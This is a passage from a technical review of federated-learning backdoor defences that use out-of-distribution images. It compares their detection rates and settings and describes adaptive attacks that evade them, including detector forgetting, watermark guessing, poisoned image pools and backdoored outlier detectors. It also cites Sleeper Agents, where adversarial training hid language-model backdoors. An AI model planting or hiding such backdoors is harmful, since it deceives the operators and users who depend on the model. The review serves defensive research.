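The source of the OOD data mainly affects the two detectors' false positive rates. Li and Dai found that BackdoorIndicator's true positive rate was at least 90% with every source, while its false positive rate was 19.0% with 300K Random Images, 22.4% with CIFAR-100, 32.3% with EMNIST and 41.3% with noise. Li and colleagues compared both detectors on three tasks. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

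| Task | OOD images | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 97.0% / 14.2% | 99.5% / 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | EMNIST | 98.0% / 24.0% | 99.5% / 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 100.0% / 57.4% | 100.0% / 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 99.0% / 44.6% | 100.0% / 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | EMNIST | 98.0% / 34.0% | 100.0% / 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 98.0% / 60.0% | 100.0% / 4.4% |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% / 57.8% | 99.5% / 2.2% |
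| EMNIST | CIFAR-100 | 97.0% / 58.7% | 99.0% / 1.5% |
| EMNIST | Noise | 100.0% / 73.5% | 99.0% / 4.8% |

Noise was the worst OOD source for BackdoorIndicator on every task. Coward's false positive rate varied much less, and noise was its best source on the CIFAR-100 task.

### Whether the best images resemble the task

The best flood images for a CIFAR-10 classifier were photographs, so "OOD" data may work only when they are nearly in-distribution. If so, the operator of a system that reads X-rays or sensor data might have no suitable data.

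Resemblance may help because a triggered input is usually a task image with something added, so OOD images that resemble the task images also resemble what the attacker will use. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about OOD images, has a similar limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that outlier exposure improved OOD detection on most benchmarks but not on MNIST digits, probably because digits look so different from natural images.

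Dai and colleagues favour another explanation, that flood images need rich visual content. Photographs contain many textures and shapes, while a handwritten character is little more than a light shape on a dark background. Their comparison of sources cannot separate the two explanations, because photographs are both visually rich and similar to CIFAR-10.

The EMNIST experiment is more informative. TrojanDam suppressed pixel-pattern attacks on a handwritten character classifier even though the OOD images were CIFAR-10 photographs, which look nothing like handwritten characters. The OOD data therefore doesn't need to closely resemble the task data, at least against that kind of trigger. Resemblance might still help, which could be tested by using characters from another alphabet as the OOD data.

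The best source of OOD data may also depend on the trigger. Noise worked better than characters in both columns of the TrojanDam table, although it looks no more like a photograph than characters do. Blended triggers are often noise patterns, so noise images may have interfered with this trigger in particular. TrojanDam adds some noise to every flood image, including the characters, so a little noise is not enough to make characters work as well as noise images. Characters could work better than noise against a semantic trigger.

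Li and colleagues conclude that BackdoorIndicator gets worse as the OOD data diverge from the task. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this, but on the CIFAR-100 task handwritten characters gave fewer false positives than CIFAR-10 photographs did. It probably matters more whether honest clients' models can distinguish the OOD images from one another. A model that barely distinguishes one noise image from another will tend to give them all the same label, and BackdoorIndicator then flags the client. This would also explain the high false positive rates on EMNIST, since training on characters does little to teach a network to distinguish photographs, but it does not explain the CIFAR-100 result.

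Similar images may also interfere more with the main task. A CIFAR classifier had lower main-task accuracy with photographs as OOD data than with EMNIST in five of six comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points. The sixth showed almost no difference.

On this evidence, varied photographs are the best starting point for TrojanDam on a photographic task. For BackdoorIndicator, it is worth trying several data sources in a simulation without an attacker and choosing the one that makes it flag the fewest honest clients. The choice of source matters much less for Coward.

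### How many images to use

More flood images make TrojanDam last longer but lower its accuracy. Dai and colleagues ran a long attack with a blended trigger and Neurotoxin, and recorded the first round in which attack success reached 35%.

| Flood images | Round at which attack success reached 35% | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 588 | 89.0% |
| 400 | 1,874 | 87.6% |
| 600 | 1,990 | 87.0% |
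| 800 | 2,104 | 86.7% |

These figures identify training rounds and are not necessarily how long the defence held. If the attack began at round 430, as in the main experiments, the defence held for only 158 rounds with 200 images and 1,444 with 400. Either way, most of the benefit comes from the first 400 images. Doubling the set to 800 added 230 rounds and lowered accuracy by about another percentage point, so the default of 800 is hard to justify unless the operator expects a very persistent attacker.

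The loss in accuracy is hard to determine from the table. If the runs differed in length, some of the loss could come from more rounds of OOD training rather than more images. The comparison figure of 90.2% is for a run without an attacker, which Dai and colleagues describe as also using TrojanDam. If it did, the figure cannot be used to measure how much the defence itself reduces accuracy.

BackdoorIndicator needs enough images for each label. Li and Dai got these results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

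| OOD images | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.6% | 53.2% |
| 200 | 88.6% | 23.5% |
| 500 | 93.2% | 23.7% |
| 800 | 95.6% | 22.4% |
| 1,100 | 96.2% | 19.3% |

The poor result with 100 images is partly a matter of counting. Each label then has about ten images, and a model has to classify all ten correctly to reach the 95% threshold. Suppose that an honest client's model still gets each image right with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the ten labels reaches the threshold is

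$$1 - (1 - 0.7^{10})^{10} \approx 25\%$$

With 80 images per label, the model would need at least 76 correct answers for one label, and the chance of that is practically zero. Random labelling makes small sets even worse, because some labels may get only five or six images. Beyond 200 images, the false positive rate hardly falls. This suggests that most of the remaining false alarms come from the model's bias towards particular classes, which adding images does not remove.

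The same counting problem arises when the task has many classes. Li and Dai argue that 800 images, or eight per label, are enough for CIFAR-100 because honest training erases the OOD task faster when there are more classes. Their test supports this, but when Li and colleagues retested it with 1,000 images, they got about three times as many false alarms. An operator with 100 classes should try a much larger set before accepting that many false alarms.

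Coward also needs more than a very small set of images. Its false positive rate was 23.7% with 200 images, only 40 of which carried the server's trigger, but between 2.2% and 4.2% with 500 to 2,000. Accuracy barely changed, so 500 to 1,000 images seem enough for a ten-class task.

### How to label them

TrojanDam draws new random labels in every round, while Coward keeps one fixed label for each OOD class. Dai and colleagues report no test of TrojanDam with fixed labels, so the benefit of drawing new ones each round is unmeasured. Clients' models were less biased under Coward than under BackdoorIndicator, but the two methods differ in more than their labels.

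When each OOD class has a fixed label, the choice of label matters little. Li and colleagues shifted Coward's labels by one, three and five classes, and the false positive rate stayed between 2.4% and 3.0%. Consistent labels cannot explain all of Coward's advantage, though. Noise has no natural classes to label consistently, but Coward still had fewer false positives on CIFAR-10 with noise as its OOD data than BackdoorIndicator had with photographs.

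The server's choice of trigger mattered more. Li and colleagues tested several server triggers against pixel-pattern, blended and semantic attacks, and false positive rates ranged from 6.1% to 17.3%. A visible noise pattern was the most consistent, at 6.1% to 7.3%, while the default warp ranged from 6.8% to 11.9%. The highest rate came from a diagonal pattern when the attacker used a semantic trigger.

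Uniform labels, which spread the probability evenly over all classes, would not work for either detector because the server has to check for a specific label. They might work for TrojanDam, since refreshed random labels have the same average effect on training. But they would remove the randomness, which may help keep the selected kernels active.

### How much to train

TrojanDam trains only a share of the network's convolution kernels. Dai and colleagues varied this share while using 400 flood images and the same attack as in the size test.

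| Share of parameters trained | Round at which attack success reached 35% | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,557 | 86.8% |
| 15% | 1,910 | 87.2% |
| 20% | 1,431 | 88.6% |
| 25% | 1,369 | 89.1% |

The defence lasted longest at the default share, 15% of the kernels. Dai and colleagues suggest that 400 images are too few to activate a larger share. Accuracy kept rising as the share grew, perhaps because each kernel has to change less when more of them learn the OOD task.

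The 15% setting with 400 images also appears in the size test, where attack success reached 35% at round 1,874 and accuracy was 87.6%. Differences of about 40 rounds or half a percentage point are therefore probably too small to matter.

An operator who cares most about accuracy should increase the share before reducing the number of images. With 400 images and a 25% share, accuracy was 89.1% and the defence held until round 1,369. With 200 images and a 15% share, accuracy was about the same but the defence failed at round 588.

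The detectors need little training. BackdoorIndicator did as well with 10 training iterations per round as with its default of 200, and its false positive rate was lower (16.0% compared with 22.4%). Coward's false positive rate fell from 11.6% with one iteration to 3.3% with five, and did not improve with more. Raising Coward's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 cut its false positive rate from 7.1% to 1.8%, but also lowered its true positive rate from 100% to 98%.

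### Protecting the main task

All three methods penalise moving the model too far from where it was before the server trained it. BackdoorIndicator needs this regularisation. Without it, main-task accuracy averaged 76.1% and varied widely between runs, compared with 84.8% at the default weight of 0.1, 86.8% at 0.2 and 86.0% at 0.3. The weight of 0.3 also gave the lowest false positive rate of any setting, 14.9%. Li and Dai's results therefore support a weight above their default.

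Coward's accuracy was 90.1% to 90.4% at every weight from 0 to 0.5. It trains for only a few iterations at a low learning rate, so the model probably drifts little. A weight of 0.3 raised the true positive rate from 93.5% to 99.0%, but also raised the false positive rate from 6.5% to 10.9%. TrojanDam uses a weight of 0.8, and Dai and colleagues report no results for other values.

The server also has to restore the batch-normalisation statistics after training on OOD data. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) likewise reports that OOD data cause these statistics to deviate significantly. Li and Dai measured what happens to BackdoorIndicator's main-task accuracy if the server skips this step:

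| OOD images | Statistics not restored | Statistics restored |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| 300K Random Images | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| EMNIST | 72.7% | 87.0% |
| Noise | 69.6% | 85.2% |

If the server does not restore the statistics, it loses more accuracy when the images are less similar to the task. With photographs, the difference was within the variation between runs, so an operator who tested only with photographs could miss a bug in the restoration step.

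### What to measure before relying on a defence

An operator can run most of these checks in a simulation that copies the real system's number of clients, data and training schedule.

1. Measure attack success without the defence, and with norm clipping alone. A low rate under the defence means little if the attack never worked. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of federated systems for detecting network intrusions, one low undefended rate reflected a weak classifier and not a robust one.
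2. Repeat each test with several random seeds. In the same study, a large difference between defences in a pilot with three seeds did not survive when the number of seeds rose to six.
3. Track attack success over time, starting the attack both early and late in training. Continue after the attacker stops, because a backdoor may persist. Dao and colleagues run attacks for 300 rounds and then train for another 300 without them. The TrojanDam results suggest running some attacks for much longer.
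4. Measure main-task accuracy with no attacker, once with the defence on and once with it off. For a detector, also record how often it flags each honest client. Wan and colleagues include a run without attackers in their tests of MARS for this reason.
5. Vary the attack as well as the OOD images. When Wan and colleagues tested BackdoorIndicator, changing the attack affected its true positive rate far more than changing the images did.
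6. Vary the number of attackers, let some of them pursue different targets, and record the extra computing time. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) recommends similar checks for systems in which each party holds different information about the same people.

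## How attackers can evade or exploit the defence

Most of the attacks described so far are older than the defences they were tested against. An adaptive attack is designed to get around a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. TrojanDam, BackdoorIndicator and Coward have each been tested against one or two adaptive attacks, but the people who designed each defence also designed the attacks on it. They had little reason to keep looking for a stronger attack, so a failed attack in these tests is weaker evidence that the defence works than a successful one is that it can be evaded.

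Evasion is not the only risk. The defence can also help an attacker, or leave weaknesses of its own in the model.

### Working around TrojanDam

TrojanDam trains the convolution kernels that a backdoor is most likely to use, so an attacker might try to avoid them. Dai and colleagues simulated an attacker who uses separately collected OOD images to estimate which kernels the server will choose, and leaves those kernels unchanged. The attacker trained a blended backdoor into a CIFAR-10 classifier for 500 rounds.

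| Share of parameters the server trains and the attacker avoids | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 15% | 19.7% |
| 20% | 16.1% |
| 25% | 14.3% |

In the main tests, a blended backdoor reached a success rate of only about 10% under two of the three training methods, so avoiding the kernels may have helped a little. Dai and colleagues explain the low rates by arguing that the remaining weights matter to the main task, so honest updates to them conflict with the attacker's.

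The paper does not report how closely the attacker's choice of kernels matched the server's. The ranking depends on the images, the added noise and the random labels, and the attacker and server used different ones. If the match was poor, the attacker was still poisoning many of the kernels the server had trained, and gained nothing from avoiding the others. The results are also a weak reason to train a larger share of the network. The server's share and the attacker's restriction increased together, so either could explain the lower success rates, and against an ordinary attacker a 25% share had failed sooner than 15%.

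The other adaptive attack used oversized updates. The attacker trained for 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the other tests. Attack success was 69.3% with norm clipping alone, 52.5% with TrojanDam but no clipping, and 18.9% with both. TrojanDam therefore depends on clipping to stop an attacker whose updates are large enough to outweigh those of honest clients.

An attacker can also raise the clipping bound under TrojanDam's default setting, which is the mean length of the round's updates. This test used the median instead. In the earlier example with nine honest updates of length 1, clipping to the mean reduced an attacker's update of length 10 to 1.9. It would reduce one of length 100 only to 10.9, so the attacker can make the clipped update as long as they like. The median stays at 1 as long as attackers make up less than half of the selected clients.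 The 18.9% result is therefore weak evidence of how the defence performs with the default setting, and an operator should use the median or a fixed bound.

### Making a model forget BackdoorIndicator's task

BackdoorIndicator flags a client whose model still performs part of the planted OOD task very well. An attacker can try to erase the task by training on clean data before training the backdoor. BackdoorIndicator's designers tested this with a pixel-pattern trigger on CIFAR-10, averaging over three runs:

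| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 53.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
| With clipping to a fixed bound | 75.3% | 13.6% | 9.9% |

Without the extra step, BackdoorIndicator caught up to 99.2% of malicious updates from this kind of attack. Clipping helps because erasing the task requires a large change to the model, and when the server shrinks that change, some of the task survives in the model it checks.

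A higher learning rate also speeds up forgetting. The next results are for mildly uneven client data and 250 rounds of poisoning, starting late in training:

| Attacker's learning rate | True positive rate | Attack success with no defence | Attack success with BackdoorIndicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 84.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.025 | 92.4% | 84.2% | 13.3% |
| 0.04 | 90.0% | 90.1% | 47.6% |
| 0.055 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 56.2% |

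Raising the learning rate from 0.025 to 0.055 increased the number of missed updates only from about 19 to 26, but attack success more than quadrupled. The size of the missed updates probably mattered more than their number. With severely uneven data, however, attack success was only 9.6% even at the highest learning rate.

Dai and colleagues found the same weakness in longer attacks that began early in training, even though they had added clipping to BackdoorIndicator. As the attacker's learning rate rose from 0.01 to 0.04, attack success increased from 36.7% to 63.6% with mildly uneven data, 43.1% to 80.4% with moderately uneven data, and 14.2% to 52.2% with severely uneven data. This may be because their clipping bound was the mean length of the updates, which rises when the attacker's update is longer.

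Large training steps make the attacker's update look unusual and so easier to detect. At a learning rate of 0.055, FLAME caught 54.4% of malicious updates with mildly uneven data and over 99% with more uneven data. The BackdoorIndicator paper suggests combining the two methods by replacing FLAME's clustering step with its own check. That would reduce false alarms but also remove the step that catches these large updates. Running both checks would be safer against this attack but would discard more honest updates.

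AutoAdapt, an existing attack, automatically evades a detector by measuring how honest models score on its test and keeping the poisoned model's score within that range. The BackdoorIndicator paper argues that AutoAdapt cannot work against its method because the attacker does not have the server's OOD images. However, the images in its experiments came from well-known public collections, and every client receives a model that has just learned the task. Whether an attacker could estimate the score from similar images remains untested.

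The designers also predicted that BackdoorIndicator would catch CerP, because its triggered images are still OOD relative to the target class. Independent tests by Wan and colleagues did not support this prediction.

### Guessing Coward's watermark

Coward flags a client whose model has lost the server's watermark, so an attacker might plant a substitute watermark. The attacker does not know the watermark's label, but there are only as many possible labels as classes. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained a similar watermark with a guessed label alongside the backdoor, and regularly changed the guess. They measured attack success in both the attacker's own model and the global model.

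| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate | Success in attacker's model | Success in global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | – | – | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Ordinary, with Coward | 100.0% | 5.0% | 98.9% | 10.1% |
| New guess every 5 rounds | 99.5% | 4.4% | 90.4% | 10.1% |
| New guess every round | 62.5% | 5.4% | 73.9% | 22.9% |

Switching every round let more than a third of the malicious updates through, but the backdoor in them was weaker. Li and colleagues attribute this to the collision effect, in which the attacker's watermark and backdoor interfere with each other inside the attacker's model because they have different labels.

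Correct guesses alone cannot explain the detection rates. With ten classes, a random guess is right about a tenth of the time, however often the attacker changes it. If correct guesses always evaded detection and wrong ones never did, Coward would have caught about 90% of updates at both switching speeds, but it caught 99.5% at the slower speed and 62.5% at the faster one. Rapid switching may help the attacker in another way, perhaps by leaving traces of several labels in the model. Coward's threshold is only 5%, so a weak trace of the right label could be enough to evade detection.

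A longer attack might raise the success rate above 22.9%, but Li and colleagues do not report results for one. If the attack lasted 200 rounds, as in the main tests, about 75 malicious updates got through.

To avoid giving the label away, a server operator should choose it at random and keep it secret, rather than use class 8, the default in the published experiments. Changing the watermark during training might also help, but Li and colleagues leave that to future work. A new watermark with a different label would have to overwrite the old one, and honest clients could look suspicious during the change.

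### Keeping a missed backdoor alive

The defender's planted task can also help an attacker whose update has already got past the defence, because some of the task's labels may match the attacker's target. Li and colleagues suggest that this overlap made BackdoorIndicator less effective when 70% of clients planted the same backdoor.

That experiment does not separate the effect of the planted task from the effect of having many attackers. Most of the OOD images have other labels, which should weaken the backdoor, so the net effect is unclear.

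Researchers could directly test whether the OOD task helps a backdoor persist by planting one, stopping the attack, and comparing how quickly the backdoor fades with and without the task. If it fades more slowly with the task, an attacker could take part for a short time and rely on the server's OOD training to keep the backdoor working. The server could reduce this risk by drawing new labels for the images in each round, so that no image keeps reinforcing the same target label.

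TrojanDam's shadow images carry a similar risk if the defence starts after the attack. An operator adding TrojanDam to a running system should therefore start from a model saved before any suspected attack.

### Planting a backdoor without task data

Attackers can use unrelated images too. *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* (Lv, Yue and colleagues, 2023) describes planting backdoors in trained models using substitute data instead of the original training data. Keeping the training set private therefore does not protect a model from someone who can change its weights, such as a person who downloads it and passes on an altered copy.

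TrojanDam's server uses CIFAR-100 photographs to change a CIFAR-10 model without badly harming its main task. An attacker may also be able to use unrelated images this way.

### Unfamiliar objects as triggers

An attacker can also use OOD inputs as the trigger. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* describes the OOD backdoor attack (OBA), in which malicious clients replace part of their data with unrelated images and give those images the target label. No one has to add a mark to the input at test time. The paper suggests that roadside trees or house numbers could act as triggers in a traffic-sign system.

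The basic attack is easy to detect because training on unrelated images changes the model so much. Multi-Krum, which compares distances between updates, admitted only 5.5% of malicious updates, and FLAME admitted 4.5%. A stealthier version, SoDa, keeps each malicious model close to one trained on clean data, which raised these rates to 60.5% for Multi-Krum and 63.3% for FLAME.

The main experiments simulated 20 clients, four of them malicious, and used handwritten digits as triggers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. Seven of the eight existing defences left attack success above 99% on both datasets. The eighth, RFA, left it at 66.9% and 78.1%, respectively. RFA replaces ordinary averaging with a geometric median, which is less sensitive to extreme updates. A perfect filter that removed every malicious update would have reduced success to 5.9% and 0%.

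These rates are not quite comparable to those elsewhere, because a CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for a handwritten digit. The attack replaces one wrong answer with another that the attacker chose. This could still be dangerous, for example if a car's software treats every tree as a speed-limit sign. It would matter much less in a system that isolates real signs before classifying them.

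None of the eight defences plants OOD data. Defences that do would probably be well suited to this attack. A model that has learned to classify every digit as "airplane" may classify many other unfamiliar images as "airplane" too. If so, under BackdoorIndicator it would score close to 100% on the OOD images labelled "airplane", and the server would flag it. Under Coward, it would lose the watermark. TrojanDam would train the global model to give similar images other labels, directly counteracting the attacker's training.

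These predictions are untested and may not hold for SoDa, which keeps the malicious model close to a clean one. That might also leave the planted task about as intact as an honest client would leave it. BackdoorIndicator often missed CerP, which constrains the poisoned model in a similar way. The server's choice of images could also matter, because photographs may interfere with a digit-triggered backdoor less than handwritten characters would.

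The same paper proposes a dedicated defence, BNGuard, based on batch-normalisation statistics. Training on unrelated images shifts these statistics, most clearly in the first such layer, which is closest to the input. The server does the following:

1. Read the running means and variances from the first batch-normalisation layer of each client's model.
2. Reduce them to four numbers, the average and the spread of the means and the average and the spread of the variances.
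3. Sort the clients into two clusters using these numbers.
4. Average only the updates in the larger cluster.

Across three experiments, BNGuard kept 99.2% of honest updates and admitted 1.5% of malicious ones. When it used a middle layer instead, it kept 66.9% of honest updates and admitted 51.6% of malicious ones. Across three levels of unevenness in client data, attack success averaged 7.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.04% on CIFAR-100.

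BNGuard needs a majority of honest clients and a network with batch normalisation. Because it always forms two clusters, it would presumably discard some honest updates in a round with no attacker. Clients also supply the batch normalisation statistics it checks, so an attacker who knew about the check could try to submit normal-looking ones. SoDa was not designed to evade BNGuard, so BNGuard's results do not show how it would perform against an adaptive attack.

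### Backdoors in outlier detectors

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs before classifying them would stop many OBA attacks, but an attacker can plant a backdoor in the detector that flags those inputs. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) describes an attack called BATOD that uses two kinds of trigger. One makes an outlier look like an ordinary input, and the other makes an ordinary input look like an outlier without changing its predicted class.

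The detection metric was AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random ordinary image as more familiar than a random outlier. Random guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%.

| Ordinary data | AUC without triggers | AUC with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.5% | 9.3% |
| Street scenes | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| Brain scans | 95.3% | 1.9% |
| Faces of public figures | 97.9% | 2.7% |

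An AUC of 7.3% means that the detector ranks a familiar and an unfamiliar input in the wrong order about 93% of the time. Older backdoor attacks were much less effective, leaving the CIFAR-10 AUC between 46.8% and 68.4%, because they are designed to make a model confuse one class with another rather than familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. Seven methods for removing backdoors failed to restore detection of BATOD's triggered images, with the CIFAR-10 AUC staying between 6.1% and 15.8%.

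The attacker in these tests controlled a tenth of the training data and had no real outliers, so Taghavi and Mirzaei made substitutes by heavily distorting ordinary images. At test time, the attacker added a trigger to both ordinary images and outliers. An attacker who could alter only some inputs would do less damage overall, but might need to get only one dangerous outlier accepted.

The main detector used the classifier's highest class probability as its measure of familiarity. Changing the measure did not help, as the AUC with triggers on street scenes was between 2.3% and 7.3% for all four measures tested. The experiments did not include a classifier trained with outlier exposure, which teaches the classifier to have low confidence on real outliers. That training would contradict the attacker's poisoned samples to some extent, but the network might still learn the trigger as an exception.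 A defender who uses outlier exposure should test the detector on triggered images as well as clean ones.

### Weaknesses the defender adds

Training on randomly labelled OOD images can cause problems even without an attacker, because it teaches a network to give definite answers to inputs that have no correct answer. Li and colleagues found that BackdoorIndicator made clients' models more biased towards particular classes on such inputs. If another part of the system treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input, the defence may make that sign less reliable.

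Labels that change over time should do less harm, because on average they push the network towards equal probabilities. However, the server trains on one set of labels within each round, and the network may be confident about that set by the end of the round. Measuring confidence on new OOD images, both during training and in the final model, would show how much of the effect remains.

A scanner could mistake a defended model for a backdoored one. TRODO, the scanner that Mirzaei and colleagues developed, treats a large rise in confidence on slightly altered OOD images as a sign of a backdoor. Training on random labels might give a clean model the same kind of "blind spots" that TRODO looks for. The scanner could also miss a real backdoor if the model is already confident about the OOD images, because that confidence has little room to rise. Both possibilities are inferences, since Mirzaei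 and colleagues did not test models protected by an OOD defence. An operator who uses such a scanner should first calibrate it on clean models trained with the same defence.

Coward poses a more concrete risk because its watermark is a backdoor. Li and colleagues write that the link between the server's trigger and the watermark label can partly carry over to the task's own images. They see this as an advantage because it makes honest clients less likely to forget the watermark, but it might also let someone who learned the trigger use it against the finished model. They do not report how often the trigger changes the model's labels for ordinary task images. The operator should measure this before release, and either keep the trigger secret or remove the watermark.

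Training against a backdoor can make it harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then tried to stop the misbehaviour with adversarial training. This could leave the backdoor in place and teach the models to recognise their trigger more accurately, which hid the unwanted behaviour from further tests.

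Suppose an attacker trains an image classifier to give triggered images the target label, while the defender trains it to give other unfamiliar images random labels. The classifier could meet both objectives by learning to distinguish the trigger more precisely from everything else. The attack success rate would then remain high for the exact trigger, even if tests with similar patterns found no backdoor.

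*Sleeper Agents* used language models and prompts that provoked bad behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about training on images with random labels. A defender could test whether OOD training makes a backdoor more selective by slightly moving or dimming a known trigger, then measuring the model's response to the exact and altered triggers before and after training. If only the response to the altered triggers falls, the defence has made the backdoor more selective without removing it.

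### A poisoned image pool

The server needs OOD images, and an attacker may be able to tamper with them if they come from a public source. How dangerous this is depends on how the server labels the images.

Randomly labelling the out-of-distribution images gives some protection if an attacker has planted triggers in them. Suppose 100 of the 800 images carry the trigger. With ten classes, about ten of those 100 get the target label and about 90 get other labels. Training on them would mostly teach the network that the trigger does not predict the target, which would help the defence.

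TrojanDam's shadow images are more vulnerable because the global model labels them. If the model has no backdoor, a shadow image containing the trigger should get an ordinary label and do little harm. But once the model begins to respond to the trigger, the image gets the attacker's target label, and the server trains the model to keep that response. Shadow labels must be spread evenly, which limits how many images can reinforce the backdoor, but averaging does not dilute their effect the way it dilutes a client's update.

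Coward's fixed labels create a different weakness. An attacker who knew which task label the server gave an OOD class, and could add triggered images to that class, could make the server itself train the backdoor into the model. Keeping the label assignment secret is an easy precaution, because Li and colleagues found that shifting the labels hardly changed Coward's performance.

A pool of out-of-distribution data can also harm the model's accuracy without containing any trigger. If the pool includes images of the task's own classes, training on them with random labels will make the model give wrong answers to ordinary inputs. This can happen by accident when public datasets overlap. A federated server has no task data to check accuracy with, so it would have to rely on clients to report the loss.

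The operator can reduce these risks by collecting images from several sources, removing any that show the task's classes, and keeping a fixed, checked copy instead of downloading new images during training. Using separate sources for the flood and shadow sets would prevent one poisoned source from affecting both. Visual checks will miss some invisible triggers, so random and regularly changed labels are still useful after vetting.

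### A dishonest server

TrojanDam, BackdoorIndicator and Coward all treat the server as the defender. The threat models of Dai et al. and Li et al. cover malicious clients but not a malicious or compromised server. Such a server could plant a backdoor directly, without getting a poisoned update past any check.

A malicious server could also plant a backdoor in ordinary federated learning, since it decides which model to send out, but the OOD defences make this harder for anyone else to notice. An auditor with access to the updates could normally repeat the averaging and confirm the result. Under these defences, however, the server is expected to alter the model every round using data and labels that it keeps secret, and a client cannot easily tell a protective OOD task from a harmful backdoor.

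Clipping does not help here because it applies only to the clients' updates. As a safeguard, the server could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its OOD images, labels and random seeds before each round, then reveal the data to an independent auditor after training. The auditor could check the fingerprints and repeat the server's training steps. This would keep the labels secret from attackers during training. However, the auditor would need the stored models and updates, and examining individual updates could expose information about clients' data.
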